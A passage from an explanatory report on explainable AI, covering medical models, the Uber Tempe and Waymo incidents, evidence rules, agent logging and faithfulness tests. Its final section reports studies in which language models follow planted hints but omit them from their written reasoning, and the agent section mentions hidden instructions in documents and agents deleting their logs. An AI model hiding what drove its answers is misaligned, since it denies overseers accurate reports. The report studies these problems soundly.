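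Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. A requirement that a medical model be "accurate" should therefore name the decision the model will inform.

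The case is good evidence for inspecting a model before anyone uses it, but much weaker evidence for showing explanations at the bedside, because the researchers who found these patterns had time to study the whole model. They noticed the asthma rule only because it contradicted what doctors know, so they could have missed a false rule that sounded plausible.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model

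Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested bedside explanations in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in the online survey. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and assessed whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

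Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. Six cases came with a model's predictions, and the last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction.

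The researchers deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, so an attentive clinician had a fair chance of noticing the bias.

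The table gives the change in clinicians' accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps restored only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw a biased model with an explanation still did much worse than they had without AI. When the biased models came without explanations, most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

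One possible reason is that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to look for bias. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that heat maps may be a poor way to show what a model does, and that training or written explanations might help more. An online survey differs from a ward, where clinicians can examine the patient but have less time to study an image. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use heat maps as a safeguard.

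Results from other experiments are mixed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Because they read X-rays for a living, they may have understood the heat maps better than the general hospital staff in Jabbour's experiment. A model's ordinary mistakes may also be easier to catch than a bias that affects a whole group of patients.

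A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but a survey of opinions can't establish that heat maps improve decisions.

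The choice of cases can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy.

The heat maps may also be inaccurate. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which tools based on heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

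### Reliability or explanation

Results like these have intensified a dispute about whether medicine needs explanations at all. Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

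Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it. On this view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may trust a recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system has usually produced correct doses. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, checks that the output does not depend on arbitrary modelling choices, a record of past use, and expert judgement.

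Durán and Jongsma also object that a second algorithm that explains the first may be just as opaque, so the doctor only gains another thing to trust. This is a good objection to heat maps, but it hardly applies to the pneumonia curves, because those curves are the model. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI. On the pneumonia data, however, the readable model was also the most accurate one that Caruana and colleagues tested. Readable models are much harder to build for X-rays.

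*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. It recommends thorough validation as a more direct route to these goals. It also points out that even a faithful explanation shows a doctor only how a model reached its output, not whether the output is true.

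Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning, just as scientists learn from simplified models that are false. They cite evidence that explanations can help people predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. A doctor who can do this can better judge how much weight to give the output and discuss it with the patient. They also argue that no single method has to solve every problem with black boxes. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) review the criticisms and likewise defend the field in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

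The defenders' case is strongest where validation is itself risky. In the pneumonia project, reading the model before any trial exposed the shortcut without putting anyone at risk. Someone who puts reliability first can answer that the project should have tested its models in a clinical trial, on the decision they were meant to inform. But a trial of a neural network that no one had inspected might have endangered asthma patients by sending them home.

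The argument about responsibility is less clear. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and could be responsible for their use of AI in the same way. McDermid and colleagues add that the weight a model gives to an input ultimately depends on decisions people made while developing it. A heat map can't show who chose the training data or accepted a certain rate of missed diagnoses, so investigators would need a record of those decisions as well.

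The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability, and Hatherley and colleagues want doctors to know a system's record and weaknesses. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

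Neither reliability nor an explanation settles what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments are convincing but that there are still reasons for fear.

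### What regulators ask for

Regulators' guidance on transparency mainly covers information about the device, and only secondarily explanations of its outputs. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as the degree to which the relevant audiences receive clear information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. If the model's logic is not available, a manufacturer can therefore follow the principles without explaining individual outputs.

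Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply to medical devices, has a similar qualification. The instructions for a high-risk system must cover matters such as its purpose, accuracy and known risks, but they must describe its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

Under American law, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if it explains its output with a heat map. For AI software more generally, the FDA has urged developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan account. Jabbour's results are a reason to doubt that such a review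 will catch a biased model.

A hospital that wants explanations to work as a safeguard therefore has to set its own requirements. For the cardiac arrest alarm, it could require a display that a doctor can read in a few seconds, showing a calibrated probability, the measurements that raised it most, and a warning if any of them are missing or out of date. It could also require the supplier to run a simulation with the hospital's own staff and show that doctors who see this display dismiss more false alarms than doctors who see only the probability, without missing more real ones.

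The hospital should also check that doctors use the content of the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a suitable method. The researchers created false explanations by shuffling the inputs and their contributions, had experts remove any that happened to be plausible, and gave the rest to doctors without telling them the explanations were false. If doctors are just as confident and make the same decisions with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations are only reassuring them.

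## Setting requirements for safety and accident investigation

A doctor who doubts an alarm can examine the patient before acting, but an automated car may do something dangerous before anyone notices a problem. People therefore have to do much of the checking before the car is on the road or after an accident. This checking involves three jobs, and explanations contribute something different to each.

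| Job | Main question | What an explanation contributes | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuring safety before use | Is the system safe enough for these roads? | How it treats whole classes of situations, and what its designers assumed | Tests and simulations that measure how often it fails |
| Supervising during use | Should somebody step in now? | A brief sign of what it has detected and what it will do next | Monitoring of the system and its supervisor, with alarms that leave time to act |
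| Reconstructing afterwards | What did it do on this occasion, and why? | The true reasons for one sequence of decisions | Records made at the time, and the exact software |

### A plausible reason or the true one

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe explanations along three dimensions.

*Source* is where an explanation's content comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc one comes from outside it. Many methods fall somewhere in between.

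*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the model used its inputs in a particular case, while a model explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge shaped the model. Some attribute explanations, such as heat maps, only identify the inputs that mattered, and others, such as decision trees, show how the model used them.

*Scope* is what the explanation is about. A justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, and a teaching explanation concerns the system's behaviour more generally. If Dana asks why she scored 98, the lender can justify the score by going through the points formula. If she asks why each postcode band takes off five points, the lender needs a model explanation, because the answer depends on past defaults.

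Sheh and Monteath imagine a service robot that takes the long way around a building. Its user wants to feel comfortable with the robot and make better use of it. Sheh and Monteath suggest that an explanation the user will accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. An untrue explanation is tolerable for a detour, but risky if the user relies on it to predict what the robot will do somewhere new.

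An investigator needs the true reason for a system's mistake, so Sheh and Monteath require an introspective source and model depth for forensic work, whether the scope is justification or teaching. (They swap the names "depth" and "scope" in that passage, but their definitions make the meaning clear.) Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An attribute explanation could show which part of the image led to the mistake, while a model explanation might also suggest where the system will repeat it.

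An explanation from an introspective source isn't necessarily useful. Publishing every boosted tree, for example, wouldn't help Dana. Sheh and Monteath point out that even a single decision tree can be uninformative if it has to approximate a simple diagonal boundary with a long series of if-then rules. The newest work they cite dates from 2018, so their complaint that researchers neglect model and teaching explanations describes the field at that time.

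### Transparency levels and vehicle recorders

The engineering association IEEE has tried to make such requirements testable. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of a transparency standard that IEEE then published as 7001-2021. It covers users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor decides whether the feature that a level requires is present. These are the draft levels for robots, in abridged form:

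| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
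| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' scale mainly requires records, rather than explanations as the users' scale does, and doesn't require reasons until level 4. That level is hard to meet with a neural network, which may contain no statement of reasons to log. The drafters also worried that an explanation generated by the system could introduce errors into the record. A buyer who asks for logged reasons should therefore ask for the underlying data too.

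The standard requires the information to be honest, which seems to rule out the robot's agreeable but untrue story about its detour. It is otherwise easy to satisfy, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot with a good manual and no recorder could qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance is misleading, so a requirement should name both the group and the level. They suggest choosing levels by the risk of harm, so a car on public roads should need a higher level than a hospital vacuum cleaner. In their example, the vacuum cleaner needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

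The rules for vehicle recorders are narrower. If a manufacturer fits an event data recorder, Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations specifies what it must capture, such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires an additional recorder that logs the software version and when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre.

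Investigators can use these records to determine whether a person or the system was driving. But neither rule requires a record of which objects the system detected or how it classified them, and investigators needed that information to explain the best-known crash of an automated car.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, built a timeline from the car's data. Its main entries are listed below, taken from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar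 made the first detection, and the classifications after that came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
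| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's way; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
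| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough but never correctly predicted her path. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore lost the record of her movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

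Another design rule removed the last chance to brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms. If the crash was still unavoidable after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

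The wrong predictions left the car too little room to stop. Within Uber's limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop. The car was more than 100 metres from the woman when it first detected her, but only about 22 metres away when the system recognised an emergency.

Investigators could not have explained the crash from the log alone. They also needed the design rules and the exact software, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies as version 2018.071.3p1. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor information. It later ran the crash's sensor data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it.

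This supports the diagnosis, but the new software included many other changes, and the company under investigation ran the test. A better test would have rerun the same data on the old software with only the rule about earlier positions changed.

Even a genuine recording can be misleading. The woman becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that no driver could have avoided her. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggested. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

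The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause, with contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it.

Uber had handled assurance and supervision badly, and its system was well equipped only for reconstruction. Before the crash, Uber had not adequately managed the risk that the system would misjudge someone crossing mid-block. Its crash history gave little warning of that risk, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents the NTSB counted in automated mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's car. The system did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact.

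### What an attribution map would have added

Suppose investigators had also had a heat map for each classification. The map at 2.6 seconds might have shown that the wheels led to the label "bicycle", and Uber's engineers could have used this to improve the classifier. But the crash depended on what the rest of the system did with the labels. A map of one classification could not show that the system had discarded the woman's earlier positions, that it delayed braking for a second, or that Volvo's emergency braking was off.

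An attribution for the predicted path would have been more useful, since it could have shown that her earlier positions did not affect it. Investigators would still have needed the design rule to learn why.

The Tempe log meets Sheh and Monteath's requirement for an introspective source in one important respect, because it contains the classifications and predictions the system actually used. It does not show how the classifier arrived at them, and the *Vehicle Automation Report* does not trace the changing labels to training data. Investigators could explain this crash without that information, but they would need it to predict which other objects the classifier would confuse. The full requirement therefore seems about right for preventing further accidents, though too strict for finding the cause of a single one.

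### A robotaxi and a school bus

More recent investigations concern cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about an incident in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

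The car moved off after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer, so an explanation of the driving model alone would leave out much of what happened. Investigators also need to know what the assistant could see and how long they had to answer, why the car requested help, and whether its sensor data conflicted with the answer. The bus also had cameras, which are useful because Waymo does not control what they record.

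Investigators also have to establish which software version the car in Austin was running. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an inquiry into similar incidents in October 2025, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. If the car in Austin had the update, the repair was not sufficient.

To supervise these cars, regulators rely partly on companies reporting their own accidents. NHTSA opened another inquiry on 28 January, five days after Waymo reported a collision (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB is investigating the same collision, which happened in Santa Monica. It reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked and that the student it hit had minor injuries. To judge whether the car should have slowed earlier, investigators would need the same kind of record as in Tempe, showing when the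 car first detected the student and what path it predicted.

### Evidence that a court can use

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The parties to a lawsuit therefore have to bring their own evidence, and the manufacturer usually holds most of it. Fresz and colleagues concluded that manufacturers need explanations that help them find defects. An injured person, however, first needs access to the manufacturer's records.

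The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses this imbalance for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that keeps no useful logs may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

AI can also analyse the evidence in an investigation. *XAI-CF* (Alam and Altiparmak, 2024) reviews its use in cyber forensics, the collection and analysis of evidence from computers, phones and other connected devices. Investigators want AI because a single case can involve more data than people can search. Alam and Altiparmak say courts are reluctant to admit an AI's analysis if nobody can explain it to legal standards. They want explanations for the AI's developers, forensic analysts, members of the court,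 and the people involved in the case, but recognise that an accused person might use one to learn how to evade the AI.

They would also let explanations be scientific or non-scientific, depending on the reader's expertise. A simple account may help a jury, but the other side's expert must still be able to test the analysis behind it. Testing it requires at least four things, whether the AI system caused the harm or analysed the evidence.

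One requirement is reproducibility. Papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, discuss *Weber*, a New York case in which an expert used the chatbot Copilot to check a damages calculation. The judge tried the query several times and got a different answer each time. The expert could not remember the original prompt, so nobody could repeat the check. If a system's output varies by chance, an expert should run it many times and report how much the answers differ.

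Reproducing a result also requires the same model version, settings and input data. Many companies update their models often, so they must deliberately keep the old versions. If Uber had kept only its September 2018 software, a rerun of the crash would have shown the car braking for the woman.

A court also needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held the evidence and what they did with it. For digital files, investigators usually compute a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can't reveal changes made before it was computed, so the system should compute one as it writes the log and send it to someone outside the company.

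A court needs to know a method's error rate under conditions like those of the case. A face-matching program that wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 1,000 would produce about 50 false matches in a search of 50,000 photographs.

#### The proposed American rule

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that presents an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable. It is less clear what applies when a party presents an AI system's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who only ran the system. Rule 901(b)(9) concerns whether evidence from a process or system is authentic. A printout can be authentic, in that it is exactly what the machine produced, and still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

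A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such output. Public comments were mixed, and in May the committee revised the draft without recommending its adoption (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

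The explanatory note to the draft gives judges a useful checklist even without a rule: whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this with expert testimony on how developers trained the system and studies that show a low error rate. The draft therefore accepts proven reliability in place of an explanation, much as Durán and Jongsma do for medicine.

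No such rule is in force, so for now lawyers have to rely on the existing rules. The parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving closer to shelving the project.

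### Reconstructing what an AI agent did

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as email, databases and other programs. Suppose the lender has an agent collect Dana's documents, request her credit file, run the points formula and send the letter. The agent refuses her because of somebody else's missed payment.

The credit bureau may have returned the wrong file, or the agent may have searched for the wrong name. A document may have contained text that the agent treated as an instruction. A loan officer may have approved the refusal without reading it. The letter to Dana would look the same in every case, so an investigator needs records that show which of these happened.

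| Record | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Which system acted, and what the lender had told it to do |
| Everything the agent read, including results from its tools | Whether it had wrong data or followed an instruction hidden in a document |
| Each request to a tool, with its exact wording and time | What the agent did, and in what order |
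| Notes carried over from earlier tasks | Whether another applicant's case affected this one |
| The agent's permissions | Whether it could do things that nobody had meant to allow |
| Messages to and from people and other agents | Whether somebody approved the action or, as in Austin, gave a wrong answer |

The log should include intermediate steps as well as the result. If the car in Tempe had kept only its final classification, "bicycle", investigators could not have seen the repeated changes that made it lose track of the woman. The lender should also store the log where the agent can't alter it, since an agent with permission to manage files might delete its own records, even by accident.

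Investigators should keep any reasoning the agent wrote down, but they can't assume it is faithful. If the agent wrote that it had checked Dana's name and date of birth, the log of its requests can show whether it did.

They can also replay the task. The credit bureau may have corrected its file since then, so they need the stored tool results to give the agent the same information again. If the agent refuses Dana in 95 of 100 replays with a certain document and in 3 of 100 without it, the document very probably caused the refusal, even if the agent wrote down a different reason. A replay is impossible if the supplier has retired the version of the model that the agent used, so the lender's contract should require the supplier to preserve that version or provide access to it.

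The lender must also decide how long to keep everything. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. But Dana might not learn about the other person's missed payment until she applies for a mortgage two years later. A sensible retention period would last at least as long as she could bring a claim.

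## Checking that an explanation is faithful and understood

The lender needs to test separately whether an explanation matches the model and what readers learn from it, because an explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If the lender uses boosted trees and sends Dana all of them, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but she can't use it. If it writes "you missed a payment" when the trees mainly used her postcode, she understands the explanation, but it is false.

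In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend testing faithfulness before running any user studies. Readers can't test it by eye because, as *Unifying VXAI* points out, an explanation that looks odd may either misdescribe the model or accurately describe an odd model.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

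If the reasons come from a surrogate, the simplest test is to count how often it reaches the same decision as the model:

agreement = applicants who get the same decision from both ÷ all applicants tested

Suppose the lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants whom the boosted trees refused, and the surrogate refuses 920 of them, an agreement rate of 92%. The other 80 applicants receive reasons from a rule that would have approved them. They can't detect this from their letters, which look like everyone else's. The lender has both decisions for every applicant, so it can identify those 80 and should at least stop sending them surrogate reasons.

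The figure also depends on whom the lender tests. Suppose the trees approved another 9,000 applicants, and the surrogate approves 8,910 of them. Agreement over all 10,000 is 98.3%, but the same 80 people still get the wrong reasons. A useless surrogate that approved everybody would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

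Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if each approved its usual share of applicants at random. The useless surrogate has a kappa of 0, and the lender's surrogate has a kappa of about 0.91.

Neither figure shows that the surrogate gives the right reasons to the other 920, because, as Rudin argued, two models can make the same decisions using different inputs.

### Changing the inputs that an explanation names

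If an explanation lists income as important, changing the income should change the output. *Unifying VXAI* sorted tests from 362 papers into 41 groups and found 75 papers that proposed a version of this idea.

Stumpf and colleagues call an explanation comprehensive if it contains everything critical to the prediction, and sufficient if it contains enough to produce the same outcome. To test whether an explanation is comprehensive, the lender replaces the named inputs with average values and checks whether the decision changes. To test whether it is sufficient, the lender keeps the named inputs, replaces all the others and checks whether the decision stays the same.

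Suppose the explanation for Dana's refusal mentions only her income. If the lender replaces her £30,000 with the average of £35,000, her score under the points formula rises from 98 to 108, above the 100 she needs for the loan, so her income mattered. But if the lender keeps her income and sets everything else to the average, she scores 119, so her income alone can't explain the refusal. Adding her missed payment lowers the score to 110, and adding her debts as well lowers it to 103. Only all four inputs together bring her below 100. Yet replacing any one of them with the average would get her the loan, so an explanation that mentioned only her postcode would pass the same replacement test.

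This kind of test can mislead if two inputs carry the same information. If the trees also used monthly repayments, changing only Dana's debts might make little difference, and the lender could wrongly conclude that debts don't matter. The change could also create an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, such as someone with no debts and large repayments. Some researchers instead remove the input from the training data and retrain the model, but they are then testing a different model.

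### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the numbers inside trained classifiers with random ones, which should have completely changed any heat map that described that learning. But some methods produced almost the same map as before. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so they would have looked convincing whatever the classifier did.

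The lender could shuffle its records of who repaid, train the trees again and produce a new explanation for Dana. If the letter still gives the same reasons, they probably don't come from the trees. This check is especially useful for letters written by a language model, which can produce the reasons lenders usually give without relying on the trees. But an explanation can pass this check and still name the wrong input.

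### Planting a known cause

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows which factors a black box's predictions really depend on. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models built so that these factors are known. The lender could create artificial records in which only the postcode determines who repays, train the trees on them, confirm that the trees predict well, and check whether its explanation method identifies the postcode.

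The largest group of tests in *Unifying VXAI*, with 119 papers, compares explanations with supposedly correct answers. Sometimes those answers are only people's opinions of what ought to matter, and *Unifying VXAI* warns that such tests tend to measure plausibility. For example, if loan officers marked income and debts as the right reasons, a faithful explanation of a model that used postcodes would get a low score.

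Even a properly planted cause may be easier to find than a natural one. This could be why the kinds of tools Karvonen and colleagues tested had done better on planted quirks.

### When attribution methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared popular attribution methods and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Practitioners often resolved these conflicts with ad hoc rules, such as choosing a favourite method.

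Two methods can give seriously different explanations of even the points formula. SHAP compares Dana with the average applicant. Gradient × input multiplies each of her values by its weight, which amounts to comparing her with an imaginary applicant whose values are all zero.

| Input | SHAP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +60 |
| Missed payments | −9 | −15 |
| Debts | −7 | −32 |
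| Postcode | −5 | −15 |

Depending on the comparison, Dana's income is either the biggest point against her or the only one in her favour. Both columns are correct, so a faithfulness test can't settle which one to use. The lender has to decide which comparison answers Dana's question.

Better methods can't remove every problem of this kind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and any other method with the same two properties can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small change in an input would raise the output. The first property is that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, as Dana's add up to −31. The second is that if one model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

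For example, a contribution of −7 from Dana's debts means that they lower her score relative to the average, but it doesn't show how her score would change if her debts fell just below £3,200. One set of boosted trees might raise her score as she pays off the first £200, while another might lower it, and SHAP could give −7 for both. The theorem doesn't imply that SHAP fails on every model. The problem doesn't arise with the points formula, because each pound of debt counts the same.

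Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The lender can check Dana's counterfactual the same way. Researchers have since used this approach to check the reasons that language models write for their answers.

### How often written reasoning names the real cause

In the best-known test for language models, researchers add a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a question, pick out the cases where it changed the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions using the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

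More recent figures are mostly higher but vary a lot. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. The models named the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They named it least often when it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5%) or the user's own opinion (53.9%).

These rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning in three ways. The first was a keyword search that counted any mention of the hint. The second added a panel of three language models for cases the search missed. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

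| Model | Keyword search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness by the second method but seventh by the third. A supplier that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore have to say how faithfulness was judged.

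Applicants would probably see even less than these figures suggest, because reasoning models write a long private draft before their answer. *Lie to Me* used a keyword count and found that about 87.5% of drafts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that draft and answer diverged in 55.4% of cases where a hint had influenced the model.

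Anthropic had said that hint tests no longer worked on its newer models because those models no longer followed the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged this in their reasoning. For many of the newer models, Redwood could see only a summary of the reasoning, so it may have missed some acknowledgements. It also failed to reproduce the original results for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps partly because a newer judge rated the same reasoning as more faithful.

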